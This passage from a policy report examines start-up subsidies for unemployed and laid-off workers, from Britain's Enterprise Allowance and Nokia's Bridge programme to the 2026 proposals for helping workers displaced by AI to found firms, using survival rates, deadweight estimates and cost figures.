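The survival rates that ministers quoted leave out people who dropped out during the first year, about 13 in every 100. The rates were 76% six months after the allowance ended (Hansard (1986)) and 65% two years after it ended (Hansard's *Enterprise Allowance* (1989)). Including the dropouts lowers the two-year rate to about 57% (65% of 87), which is probably the source of the 57% that an MP quoted in Hansard (1989).

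Of the firms that closed, 64% did so in the year after the allowance stopped. Right after closing, 61% of the owners were unemployed and 30% were in paid work. In the German survey after 40 months, by contrast, far more former founders had paid jobs than were unemployed. A business failure probably hurts its owner more in a slump, since few other jobs are available.

### Repairs, shops and crowded local markets

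In every survey, over half of the British founders had opened a repair business or gone into retail, mostly running shops. The repair businesses mainly fixed cars or did simple jobs around the home. Two-thirds of founders worked from home, and most were sole traders competing with other local businesses. Manufacturing made up about 13% of firms in the early surveys, similar to its share of all new businesses at the time, but its share had fallen to 9% by 1988.

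Scott attributes this pattern to low entry costs and to the founders' schooling and skills. The scheme's conditions probably contributed too, because £1,000 and £40 a week can buy tools or a few weeks' stock, but not much machinery. If half of the 1987–88 entrants chose repairs or retail, about 53,000 people entered those trades with public support in one year. In effect, the government was paying people to compete for limited local spending while many of their neighbours were out of work.

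Nobody measured how quickly these local markets filled up, but there is some indirect evidence. Owners who closed their firms mainly blamed weak demand, too much competition and lack of capital. The closures after the allowance ended are also consistent with crowded markets, since a car mechanic in a crowded town can stay open while the state pays £40 a week and then close when the payments stop.

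Later founders also did worse. In the figures that ministers used in 1989, 65% of those who had completed the year on the allowance were still trading two years after it ended. In a survey published in 1991, which probably covered people who entered around the peak, 58% were. The number of extra jobs per 100 surviving firms fell from 114 in the 1988 survey to 64 in 1989, then rose to 83 in 1991. The OECD volume attributes the decline to recession, but British unemployment was still falling in 1989.

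Crowded markets could explain these results, but so could the shorter waiting period, which may have let in less prepared people, and the sharp rise in interest rates at the end of the decade. If crowding was the main cause, a few years of large intakes were enough to lower the survival rate noticeably.

### How many people the allowance took off the register

In 1986 the Department of Employment estimated first-year deadweight at 45% of entrants, after allowing for the benefit to people who started earlier because of the scheme. It put displacement at around 50% but warned that this figure was very uncertain. The estimate came from surveys of founders and from evaluations of two training schemes for redundant workers. That October a minister told Parliament that no one had studied the scheme's overall impact on existing patterns of employment (Hansard). The French industry data later suggested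 displacement above 40%, so the British figure may have been about right.

Removing 45 of every 100 entrants as deadweight leaves 55, and removing half of those for displacement leaves about 27. The department estimated a larger effect, with unemployment falling by 35 for every 100 entrants while they received the allowance, presumably because it also counted people the founders hired. Ministers put the net cost per person taken off the unemployment register at £1,846 in 1989, excluding administration.

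David Storey, an economist who studies small firms, made a longer calculation, which Scott reproduces. Storey estimated that 100 new firms cut unemployment by 31, at a cost of about £2,000 for each person. The 31 is easy to misread, because it is the sum of the effects over five years:

| End of year | Firms still open, per 100 starts | Jobs left after deadweight and displacement | Fewer people unemployed, discounted |
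|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 59 | 19 | 8 |
| 3 | 50 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 | 14 | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | 11 | 3 |

The scheme never reduced unemployment by more than about 11 people per 100 starts. The £2,000 is therefore the cost of keeping one person off the unemployment register for a year, about what a single person would have drawn in unemployment benefit over a year around 1990. On these figures the scheme roughly paid for itself, but it did not create 31 lasting jobs.

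Storey's estimate for the first year is much lower than the department's because he counted only full-time jobs and assumed that every two of them took one person off the register. That effect seems too low for the founders' own jobs, since nearly all founders had been claiming benefit. He also assumed that deadweight rose from 50% in the first year to 70% in the fifth, because people who would have started anyway tend to last longer. If so, a survival rate measured after several years is a weaker guide to the subsidy's effect than one measured early on.

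In 1988 the National Audit Office found that about two-thirds of the businesses employed no one, and that fewer than 4% accounted for more than 60% of the extra jobs.

### The New Enterprise Allowance

From 1991 local bodies ran the British scheme under their own rules, and in 1995 the government stopped tying it to unemployment. A smaller national scheme, the New Enterprise Allowance, followed in 2011. Participants worked on a business plan with a mentor, then received roughly their usual benefit for 13 weeks and half of it for another 13. They could also apply for a loan of up to £1,000, according to a planning document from the Department for Work and Pensions. The allowance totalled at most £1,274, compared with £2,080 for a full year in the 1980s, when prices were much lower.

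The Department for Work and Pensions reported that 239,000 people had started on the scheme by June 2019, and 128,000 of them had set up 131,000 businesses. That is about 16,000 businesses a year, a small fraction of the earlier scheme's intake. The scheme was closed to new referrals by 2022 (Department for Work and Pensions' *New Enterprise Allowance*).

The Department for Work and Pensions' *New Enterprise Allowance Survey* (2016) covered 1,500 people who received the weekly payment between November 2013 and April 2014. When interviewers called them in the summer of 2015, 94% had started trading, and 80% of these were still in business. The most common activities were retail and vehicle repair (14%), construction (13%) and professional or technical work (13%), a wider spread than in the 1980s. More than half of the founders had worked in the same sector before.

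The businesses were tiny. Among those still trading, 58% took in less than £1,000 a month before expenses, and 37% took in less than £500. In 81% of cases the owner was the only worker. Many of these founders must have relied on a partner's income, benefits or other work, so the 80% survival rate greatly overstates how many were making a living from their business. Half of those who had closed said the business did not bring in enough to live on. Just over 40% of all those who had closed were now in a paid job, and 34% were back on benefits.

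Founders with degrees were among the least likely to still be trading, at 75%, compared with 86% of those with vocational or other post-secondary qualifications. Graduates may have found it easier to return to a paid job, but the figures give no reason to expect displaced office workers to keep their firms going longer than tradespeople.

### Would they have started anyway?

In Caliendo's review, 40% of founders in Sweden, 56% in Denmark and 60% in France said they would have started without support. The review draws on a 1994 World Bank paper, so the Danish and French figures probably describe the schemes of the 1980s and early 1990s, well before France's 2002 insurance reform. The British figures fall in the same range.

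| Scheme | Would have started anyway | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2008 audit | about 40% | survey of recipients |
| Britain, Enterprise Allowance, 1986 | 45% | new entrants, adjusted for earlier starts |
| Denmark | 56% | founders' answers |
| France | 60% | founders' answers |
| Britain, New Enterprise Allowance, 2015 | 61% | founders still trading |

The differences between countries probably reflect the surveys as much as the schemes. In the 1980s, British founders whose firms survived were more likely than the others to say they would have started anyway. Surveying only founders who are still trading, as was done for the 61% figure, therefore gives a higher share of such answers than surveying everyone.

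There are also good reasons to think that such answers overstate deadweight. They leave out any help the subsidy gave the firm later, and they rely on what people say they would have done, when people often don't act on their plans. Henri Le Marois, who ran a business-support network in northern France, told the OECD conference that only about one in five French people with a business idea acted on it in a given year. Founders who would have started anyway might also have started later or with less preparation. Many such recipients of the New Enterprise Allowance said that the support got them into business faster and better prepared.

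Other influences can make these surveys overstate the subsidy's effect. The British department questioned people as they entered the scheme, when they had the most reason to call the money essential. In Wearside, a depressed industrial area in north-east England, most applicants to the local scheme in the early 1990s said at the start that they would not have gone ahead without the allowance. Standard questions also miss people who put off opening their firms to qualify. In a 1993 follow-up of the British scheme, 13% of participants had done so. For them, the subsidy was worse than wasted because it delayed their businesses.

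The way governments pay the organisations that run a scheme can also affect who gets help. After 1991 the British government paid local bodies partly according to how many firms survived. One in central Scotland responded by choosing participants more strictly and giving them more training. Strict selection favours people with solid plans, savings and customers, who are also the most likely to have managed without help.

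Riksrevisionen made two estimates of deadweight in the Swedish programme, about 40% from its survey and just over 20% from official records, and thought the lower one more likely. It concluded that seven or eight in ten recipients would not have started a business without the grant. But estimates from records usually rely on how many similar unemployed people became self-employed without support. As in the German matching studies, many of those people probably had no business idea, which makes the grant look more necessary than it was. The true Swedish figure is probably between 20% and 40%.

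## Nokia's start-up grants for laid-off staff

Nokia's scheme is a closer comparison for people who lose office jobs to AI than most of the state programmes are. When the Finnish company wound down its phone business from 2011, thousands of engineers, managers and marketing staff lost their jobs at about the same time, and Nokia gave money to those who wanted to start firms. Economists have since followed them through Finland's official registers and found less favourable results than the company reported.

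### What staff could choose

Nokia's share of the world market for mobile phones fell from about half in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, to below 20% three years later. In *Nokiasta lähteneet ryhtyivät innolla yrittäjiksi ja bisnesenkeleiksi*, Rouvinen, Breznitz and Pajarinen (2025) count 22,344 people who left Nokia's Finnish operations between 2008 and 2014, equal to 1.5% of Finland's private-sector jobs. The total includes staff who moved to other companies when Nokia outsourced or sold their units.

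When Nokia closed a factory in Bochum, Germany, in 2008, it faced large demonstrations and calls for a boycott. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) reports that the board approved the Bridge programme in early 2011 to handle the next layoffs better. Nokia's launch statement, now published by Microsoft as *Nokia launches comprehensive social responsibility program for employees and communities* (2011), listed four options: another job at Nokia, a job elsewhere, a new business, or retraining and similar "career renewal". Nokia later added a fifth, under which staff could propose a plan of their own. Everyone could stay on the payroll through 2011. A founder told the BBC (*The upside to being let go by Nokia*) that people who expected to lose their jobs in six months kept their Nokia laptops and email addresses in the meantime.

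*How a laid-off employee becomes an entrepreneur* (Kang, Rannikko and Tornikoski, 2017) reports that the programme ran until 2014 in Finland, Denmark, India, Romania, Britain and the United States. In India it also reached former factory workers in Chennai, according to People Matters' *Nokia India implements 'Bridge' program*.

Each founder could receive €10,000 to €25,000, and up to four could pool their grants in one firm. A local Bridge team judged the business plans and gave more to firms it expected to grow, such as technology companies, than to one-person service businesses. Founders had to promise to work full-time in the firm for at least a year. Nokia took no shares, so the money went to the founders personally and they paid income tax on it. They got help with their business plans and introductions to incubators and possible partners. In Finland, Aalto University's Startup Center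 coached some of them. Aalto University's *PulseOn Oy sprung up from the Nokia Bridge Program* describes two men who had developed heart-rate measurement at Nokia and founded a company in 2012.

The grant came on top of severance pay. Staff who agreed to leave before the layoff negotiations ended typically received 6 to 18 months' salary, depending on how long they had worked at Nokia. Nokia's displaced workers had an average income of about €53,000 a year in 2021 prices, so the severance was worth roughly €26,000 to €80,000, usually more than the grant.

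### Nokia's figures and what supports them

Nokia's totals include almost 18,000 people worldwide, 5,000 of them in Finland. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues describe them as participants, but Kang and colleagues describe them as the people eligible, so it is unclear how many used the programme. Nokia counted about 1,000 new firms from the programme, including more than 400 in Finland with 550 founders. It classed 40% of the Finnish firms as information technology, 30% as consulting and professional services, and 30% as other.

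Nokia's best-known result is that 60% of staff knew their next step on the day they left. According to the summary in Future Skills Centre's *Nokia's bridge program*, the figure also appears in a Harvard Business School case by Sucher and Winterberg (2015), in which Nokia's leaders look back on the programme. A "next step" could be a job, a course or a business plan, and the figure doesn't show how many staff would have had one without the programme.

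Nokia put the cost of the Finnish start-up grants at €10.6 million, or about €19,300 per founder, within the range of €10,000 to €25,000. The total excludes severance, coaching and grants in other countries.

Register data broadly support Nokia's count of Finnish firms. Rouvinen and colleagues found 427 start-ups that people leaving Nokia between 2008 and 2014 had founded or joined as part-owners. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues found 362 new firms among the roughly 11,800 people who left in seven rounds of layoffs from 2009 to 2012. Neither dataset identifies who received a grant, and both include people who left before Bridge began. Nokia's total may also include some existing firms. In a survey of the Finnish founders, 11% already had a company when they joined the programme and 5% had bought a company or a share in one.

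### The founders and their firms

Aalto University's Small Business Center carried out that survey in May 2013, and senior Nokia representatives helped to design it. Kang and colleagues analysed 153 of the replies. The founders were an unusual group, with 91% holding a university degree and just over half having worked in research and development. Only 8% had been entrepreneurs before Nokia. As their main reason for starting a firm, 41% said they had long wanted to run a business and now had the chance, while 12% said it was their only way out of unemployment. They valued the money more than any other part of the programme.

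Their firms started small and quickly. About 55% of the founders had set up alone, and 71% had spent two months or less on the business plan. About 58% of the firms received less than €20,000 in total. Nearly half had a business relationship with Nokia, for example as a supplier or consultant, but most owners did not think this affected their results much.

In the survey, 93% of the firms were still active. Kang and colleagues compared this with an OECD figure of about 70% for new firms after two years. The comparison is unfair because the programme was only two years old and founders had promised to stay with their firms for one of those years. Owners who had closed their firms were probably also less likely to reply.

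The register studies use better comparison groups. Rouvinen and colleagues compared people who left Nokia with 24,006 who left nine other large technology companies in Finland. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues matched workers Nokia laid off with people of similar age, schooling, field, length of service and home region who lost jobs at other Finnish firms within two months of Nokia's layoffs.

| Outcome | Firms of former Nokia staff | Comparison firms |
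|---|---|---|
| Active after three years (Rouvinen and colleagues) | 79.9% | 87.9% |
| Growth in sales over three years, surviving firms (Rouvinen and colleagues) | 53% | 36% |
| Growth in jobs over three years, surviving firms (Rouvinen and colleagues) | 25% | 36% |
| Active after eight years (Barrios-Fernández and colleagues) | about 40% | about 50% |
| Employees after eight years, surviving firms (Barrios-Fernández and colleagues) | just over 4 | just over 4 |

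The three-year growth figures divide the change by the average of the first and last values, which stops a few tiny firms from dominating the result. Once Rouvinen and colleagues adjusted for differences in the firms' age, size, industry and location, the gap in job growth disappeared. The gap in sales growth shrank to 16%, and the evidence for it was weak. The evidence was much stronger for firms with a founder from a research or development job. Their sales grew 50% faster than those of similar firms from the other technology companies, and they were no more likely to close.

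Former Nokia staff therefore started more firms, but those firms closed sooner. The surviving firms ended up about as large as other firms, whereas Germany's subsidised founders hired far fewer people than ordinary founders. Fewer than 3% of the Nokia firms had more than 40 workers after eight years, about the same share as in the comparison groups.

### How many firms the grants added

Barrios-Fernández and colleagues estimate that displaced Nokia workers with degrees who left in 2009, before the Bridge programme began, were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start a firm than similar people from other employers. After it began, the gap was 5.4 points, so the grants and coaching may have added 1.9 points. That increase was not statistically significant, and it could also reflect a change in who was leaving Nokia, since the comparison group corrects only for changes that affected other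 employers' staff too.

Taking the 1.9-point estimate at face value, Barrios-Fernández and colleagues calculate that Bridge led to about 60 extra firms in Finland. That is 15% of the 400 or so that Nokia counted, which would mean that around 85% of the funded firms would have opened without the grant. This deadweight is higher than in any of the European surveys of founders, but the estimate is imprecise, so the true share could be a good deal lower or higher. There is also no sign that the grants strengthened the other firms, which could have justified the spending despite the deadweight. Relative to the comparison groups, firms founded after Bridge began performed no better than those founded before, and perhaps slightly worse.

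A high figure is plausible because layoffs push people to start businesses even without a grant. Rouvinen and colleagues cite studies from Norway and Sweden in which a crisis at the employer almost doubled the chance that workers would become entrepreneurs. Nokia's severance pay probably also helped people start firms. Neither register study separates the effect of severance from that of the founders' skills, savings or contacts, so nobody knows whether the grant would have made more difference to people who had no severance.

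The grants cost about €177,000 for each of the 60 extra firms. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues estimate that these firms provided 9,332 months of employment over eight years, or about 100 jobs at any one time, at a cost of €1,136 per month of employment. An extra month of work under the German subsidy cost a similar amount, but the Finnish figure, unlike the German one, does not subtract the work founders would have found anyway. It also leaves out displacement, which neither register study measured. Displacement in Finland was probably lower than for British car mechanics, because many of the firms sold apps and other digital products that were not tied to a local market.

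Bridge had no detectable effect on unemployment or income among laid-off staff as a whole. Three years on, former Nokia workers were about five percentage points more likely to be unemployed than the comparison group, and their incomes had fallen by about 10% more. Other accounts are more favourable. Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen (2022), in *Structural Change in the ICT Sector*, found that more than three-quarters of those who left between 2009 and 2014 had found a new job and that 9.6% were unemployed. The findings are compatible because people laid off elsewhere in Finland also found new jobs, and did so faster.

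### Would workers displaced by AI have the same advantages?

Nokia's engineers lost their jobs in an industry that was still growing. Apple and Google had beaten Nokia, but someone who had written software for its phones could learn to write it for an iPhone. In 2012 Nokia and Microsoft each pledged up to €9 million for an app start-up programme at Aalto University, according to Microsoft's *AppCampus set to boost app economy* (2012). The two pledges together exceeded what Bridge spent on grants in Finland. The founders who stayed close to their old work benefited most. Their firms in electronics, telecoms, programming and engineering survived as well as the comparison firms, while firms that former Nokia staff started in other industries closed more often.

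AI is more likely to reduce the price of the skill itself. If a company replaces its copywriters with AI, other companies will be doing the same, so a former copywriter who starts a copywriting firm enters a shrinking market. Some displaced programmers may be closer to the position of Nokia's former staff, if customers want more software as it gets cheaper.

Skilled staff from a failed technology company don't always found strong firms, even when the industry is growing. Norsk Data, a Norwegian minicomputer maker, missed the shift to personal computers and collapsed. Two studies by the economist Møen, summarised by Rouvinen and colleagues, found that the collapse had no significant effect on the rise of a new generation of successful start-ups, and that firms founded by former Norsk Data staff did, if anything, slightly worse than other spin-offs.

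Most workers in Finland could also draw unemployment benefit worth 60% to 70% of their old wage for up to 500 days. Founders without a Bridge grant could apply for the public start-up subsidy. Arbora Global reports that employers have had to provide job coaching in layoffs since January 2017. Microsoft, which bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and later closed it, ran a similar programme called Polku, and its participants had started nearly 200 businesses by autumn 2017. An American who loses a job to AI may have a few weeks' severance and about six months of benefit. A grant of €20,000 would matter more to that person than it did to a Nokia engineer with a year's salary in the bank, so it might produce less deadweight. It would also have to cover rent, leaving less for the business.

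About half of Nokia's displaced workers in Finland had no degree, and many of them had assembled phones in factories that Nokia was closing. These workers are probably a better guide than the engineers to how people would fare when their kind of work is disappearing. They were entitled to the same severance and grants, but only 3% to 4% became entrepreneurs, no more than among similar workers laid off elsewhere. Three years after the layoffs, a quarter of them were unemployed.

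## The 2026 proposals to help displaced workers found firms

Nokia funded new firms started by its own laid-off workers. In 2026, OpenAI and several commentators proposed help for people who lose work to AI at any employer. Most of the proposals are only a few sentences or paragraphs long, and none has the detailed rules of the older state schemes.

### OpenAI's "AI-first entrepreneurs"

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published on 6 April 2026, contains 20 ideas. One of them, "AI-first entrepreneurs", is to help workers turn "domain expertise into new companies" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*) while AI handles accounting, marketing and procurement (Nicastro, 2026, *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*). Founders would also get a "startup-in-a-box" of model contracts and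 back-office services shared by many firms. OpenAI suggests funding them through microgrants and revenue-based financing, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk. Worker organisations would help deliver the support.

With revenue-based financing, a lender takes a share of the firm's sales until it has received an agreed sum. If it advances $10,000 and takes 8% of sales until it has received $13,000, a firm selling $10,000 a month would repay it in about 16 months, but one selling $1,500 a month would take nine years. In Britain's New Enterprise Allowance, 58% of the surviving firms took in less than £1,000 a month. Private lenders would probably avoid such firms unless the government covered their losses.

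OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* accepts that markets usually work well on their own, but argues that governments should step in when a new technology brings risks that existing institutions can't handle. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a September paper addressed to G20 ministers, develops the case for new firms. Most people used to need an employer, or a lot of capital, to make use of programmers, designers and market researchers. With AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, a founder could build a prototype before hiring anyone, earn money before looking for investors, or serve a market too small for a large company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects "the greatest boom" yet in small-business founding (quoted in Kelly 2026, *We are about to see the greatest boom*).

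OpenAI also concedes in the September paper that cheaper tools may not lead to more competition. Established firms could capture most of the gains because they have more data, capital and computing power, and better ways to reach customers. OpenAI therefore asks governments to give founders computing credits, technical help, and simpler ways to register a firm and win public contracts.

This reasoning assumes that overhead is what stops people from founding firms. The older programmes only partly support this. Project GATE taught Americans accounting and marketing, and its effect on business ownership was gone after five years. AI might do better, since it does the books instead of teaching people how. But British owners who closed their firms mainly blamed weak demand, competition and lack of capital, and AI bookkeeping solves none of these.

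### Critics and the first grants

Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the idea "a product pitch, not a policy", because OpenAI gives state and federal government no role in it. The criticism is fair on the main point, since OpenAI sells the tools that would replace the bookkeeper and does not name a public body to pay for the grants or choose the founders. Salvaggio also points out that there is little solid evidence on who spends time checking AI output, though in a solo business it can only be the founder.

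He also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency. It lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that included a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, and now wants governments to widen access to AI. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to regulation by a single state or to the bill's details. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that many readers of the April paper doubted OpenAI's motives.

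Libertarians liked this part of the paper better than the rest. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Nicastro that model contracts and shared back offices can be critical for new firms. Nicastro objects that OpenAI also wants higher taxes on capital gains, which would discourage investment in start-ups. That objection matters for firms that need outside investors but hardly applies to a laid-off designer working alone.

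In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which announced the paper, OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered money to researchers who would test them. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to choose a proposal to develop, evaluate or challenge, so a trial of start-up support would have qualified. More than 400 people and organisations responded.

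In August, OpenAI chose 14 projects, which it describes in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It describes none of them as a trial of start-up support. The closest is a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy of ways to spread ownership, such as employee shareholding and citizen investment. The Abundance Institute also received a grant, for work on energy.

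The grants were also too small for a serious trial. The 14 projects share $1 million, about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Project GATE spent $1,321 on each person it trained, so $71,000 would have trained about 54 people at 2003–05 prices, with nothing left for grants to them. The projects also last six months. The last American trial followed founders for 18 months, and even that was probably too short to show an effect on earnings.

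OpenAI offers practical help to businesses in general. It pays local partners to give small businesses free help with AI (OpenAI's *OpenWorks*), and in September it announced joint training with America's SBDC, a national network of advice centres (OpenAI's *Helping small businesses put AI to work*). The US Small Business Administration also offers small firms AI tools, computing and training (GovCIO Media's *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*). Displaced workers who found firms can use these services, but so can their established competitors.

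### The case from the American right

*How To Fuel An Entrepreneurship Revival To Save America*, published in June 2026 by the conservative online magazine The Federalist, argues that job losses will make people more willing to risk starting a business, but that they will lack advice and capital. Its example is a hot-sauce maker who knew his product well but didn't know how to get a licence, pay payroll taxes or judge a bank's terms. He spent many long days solving problems he had not expected, and built up the business through farmers' markets before selling online. Someone living on six months of unemployment benefit has less time to learn how to run a business.

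The article proposes incentives for banks, accountants and law firms to advise founders for free. If that fails, governments could require the banks that help them issue debt to give this advice. To provide capital, the article proposes requiring private equity funds to set aside part of the money that benefits from the carried-interest tax break, which taxes fund managers' share of profits at a lower rate. It puts the total that benefits at $98 billion, 5% of which would be $4.9 billion. The Small Business Administration would distribute the money set aside as grants and loans through local lenders.

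The fund would provide far more money than displaced workers are likely to use. If 3.6% of the 208,000 people in Goldman's count of AI layoffs took part, as in the Washington State trial, about 7,500 people would start firms. Grants of $20,000 each would cost $150 million, or 3% of the fund. Most of the money would go to people who had not lost a job, and a large share of them would probably have started a firm without a grant. The article predicts much larger job losses, citing a forecast that AI will displace about 20% of the world's workforce by 2030. The cuts that American employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 came to less than 0.1% of the labour force.

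### Anthropic and other American proposals

In June, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published an economic policy framework. It sets out responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks, but recommends no start-up support at any level. The nearest measures are easier entry to licensed occupations and investment accounts that people could draw on for retraining, relocation and other costs of changing work. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and easier entry could help a displaced office worker who wants to set up in a licensed trade. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

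OpenAI expects displaced workers to build firms on what they know, but Anthropic warns that AI is "steadily compressing the value of skills" that took years to learn, even while unemployment looks normal. If Anthropic is right, the expertise these founders mainly rely on would be losing value just as the subsidy starts. This would matter less for founders whose expertise is in knowing customers or local rules than for those who sell text or code.

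A smaller group, Open Frontier, proposed a federal plan in November that combines AI safeguards with routes into work and business ownership. EconoTimes' *Open Frontier Proposes Federal AI Plan to Expand Work Access* reports that the plan recommends a 12-month pilot in three states and one metropolitan area for young workers, career changers and small businesses. Results from a pilot that short would probably overstate the lasting benefit of any start-up support it included, because early gains can fade, as they did in Project GATE.

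### Chinese cities and one-person companies

Local governments in China already support people who start AI-based firms. They call these firms one-person companies, or OPCs, and define them by a single founder who uses AI tools for everything from product development to customer service. According to Caixin's *China Bets on AI 'One-Person Companies' to Boost Employment* (2026), the governments want more jobs and innovation. The firms can be larger than their name suggests, as Yangpu, a district of Shanghai, describes them as typically having fewer than ten people (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangpu unveils 1-year support package for OPC startups* (2026)).

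The targets below come from Shenzhen Daily (2026), Hangzhou Municipal Government (2026) and China Services Info's *One-person companies find home in Yangtze River Delta*. A "community" is a shared site for one-person companies.

| Place | Period | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 2026–27 | more than 10 communities, 1,000 high-growth AI start-ups and 10,000 AI professionals |
| Suzhou | by 2028 | more than 30 communities, 1,000 new one-person companies and 10,000 people |
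| Lin-gang, Shanghai | three years | 10 communities, 1,000 teams and 10,000 entrepreneurs |
| Shangcheng, Hangzhou | announced in March | 10 communities and 100 AI companies |

The support is mainly cheap office space, computing power, investment funds and services. Hangzhou has a 1 billion yuan fund for these firms. Its Shangcheng district has promised at least 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year, with workspaces and living support for new founders and mentoring for growing firms, according to The Star's *'One-person companies' taking economy by storm* (2026). Lin-gang offers more than 60 services (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Lin-gang Special Area boosts solo ventures with robust support* (2025)). Yangpu gives founders who enter its start-up competitions up to five days of free accommodation twice a year.

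These schemes mostly aim to attract AI talent. Their targets are for numbers of sites, firms and professionals, not people who leave unemployment, and Shenzhen's stated goal is to become a leading centre for AI and solo founders (Shenzhen Daily's *SZ boosts support for AI solo ventures* (2026)). Free accommodation for competition entrants is more useful to a young programmer from another city than to a laid-off bookkeeper with a mortgage.

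Deadweight could also be high. In the first half of 2025, before Shenzhen and Lin-gang launched their plans, 2.86 million one-person companies were registered, 47% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily. Most were probably ordinary small firms, so the figure shows only that many people were founding companies alone without this support. China Daily (2026) also reports that more than 30 firms moved into a new community in Shanghai's financial district within a week of its opening in April 2026. Few of them can have been founded that week. One tenant, who had started his business in 2023, said that subsidies were not his main reason for coming.

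The Chinese schemes help founders find customers, which the European ones mostly did not. Shenzhen's Bao'an district has opened local industries to these founders so they can test products on real problems. Wang Nuo, an investor who has backed ten such firms, told Caixin that orders matter most at this stage. Help with orders may be the most useful part of the Chinese approach for other countries to test.

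### Retraining, cash and wage insurance

Governments could spend the same money in other ways. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) lists retraining accounts, monthly tax credits and health insurance that people keep between jobs, but no start-up support. The insurance would help founders too, since Americans who lose a job often lose their health cover. Brookings also recommends clearer rules on who counts as an independent contractor, which would make it harder to pass off employees as self-employed.

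The strongest argument for retraining is that it can lead to a job that already exists, whereas a founder has to find customers. Anthropic judges the evidence on traditional government retraining programmes mixed, but cites significant income gains from shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries. These courses help only if the employers are still hiring when the courses end.

Cash reaches people who will never start a firm, and they made up well over 90% of eligible claimants in the American trials. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer unemployment benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage job search. Cash can also support founders if the rules let them keep it.

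Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. If it covers half, someone who moves from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 one receives $10,000 a year for a limited time. Its strongest point is cost, because American research cited by Anthropic suggests that it pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax, though results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Start-up support is a better option than wage insurance when few jobs are available, even at lower pay.

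OpenAI separately proposes cash, training and wage insurance through safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises the proposal for limiting some of this help to "industry-specific displacement", which recalls the strict eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Start-up support limited to AI layoffs would have the same problem, because applicants would have to prove why they lost their jobs. The German subsidy avoids this by accepting people on unemployment insurance regardless of why they lost their jobs.

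### What the proposals leave out

The two main American proposals for start-up support omit most of the rules that the evaluated schemes relied on.

| | Germany since 2011 | US Self-Employment Training pilot | OpenAI | The Federalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income while starting | benefit plus €300 a month | benefit without job search, in two of four cities | none | none |
| Money for the firm | none separately | up to $1,000 | microgrants or revenue-based financing | grants and loans |
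| Screening | caseworker decides | experience in the field | none specified | none specified |
| Business plan | outside body approves it | required for the $1,000 | none specified | none specified |
| Duration | 6 months, then up to 9 at €300 | 12 months | none specified | none specified |

The most serious gap in these proposals is income support. Most American states do not let people draw unemployment benefits while they work full-time on a new business. Someone with 20 weeks of benefits left at $400 a week would give up $8,000 by opening a firm, so a $5,000 microgrant would leave them $3,000 worse off. Britain created its Enterprise Allowance in the 1980s to remove this penalty. Congress could do the same by extending Self-Employment Assistance to every state. OpenAI's grants or The Federalist's loans could then go towards the business instead of rent.

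Without a time limit, a government can't estimate what a scheme will cost, and founders can't plan for when support ends. Germany's six months of full payments would be a sensible starting point.

Screening is harder to copy, because giving every founder AI tools would produce more of the polished but uninformative business plans that German chambers already receive. The American pilot required experience in the field, which is harder to fake because an official can check with a former employer. That requirement would also suit OpenAI's idea of building firms on what people already know, provided customers still want to pay for that knowledge.

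## Does AI help people start and run small firms?

Someone setting up a business alone used to pay a web developer, a designer and a bookkeeper, or learn to do their work. AI now does much of it for the price of a subscription, and OpenAI's "AI-first entrepreneurs" idea relies on this. AI can also answer practical questions about licences and payroll taxes.

### Which start-up costs fall

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) searched the web for evidence of how young American firms use generative AI. They found the most evidence of use in engineering, marketing and operations, and the least in finance and accounting. This may understate how much firms use AI for bookkeeping, since much of the evidence came from company blogs and job adverts, where firms have more reason to mention using AI for coding than for invoices.

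AI does little to reduce other obstacles to starting a firm. It can fill in a licence application, but the founder still has to pass any exam and wait for the decision. It doesn't lower the rent on a shop. It can write to 500 possible customers in an afternoon, but a new firm still has no past clients to vouch for it.

For many founders, the largest cost is supporting themselves until the business brings in income. Suppose a laid-off claims manager becomes an insurance consultant. Without AI, the new firm would spend $3,000 on a website, $2,400 on a year's bookkeeping, and $1,600 on contracts and advertising copy. AI might save most of this $7,000. But if the first regular client arrives after six months and the household needs $2,500 a month, the founder still needs $15,000 for living expenses.

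If lower costs for office work matter, new firms should appear mainly in trades that need little equipment. Research from China supports this. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the map into cells of about five square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the cells with AI patents each gained about five extra firms per quarter, or about 51,000 in total, which is 6% of all new firms in the country.

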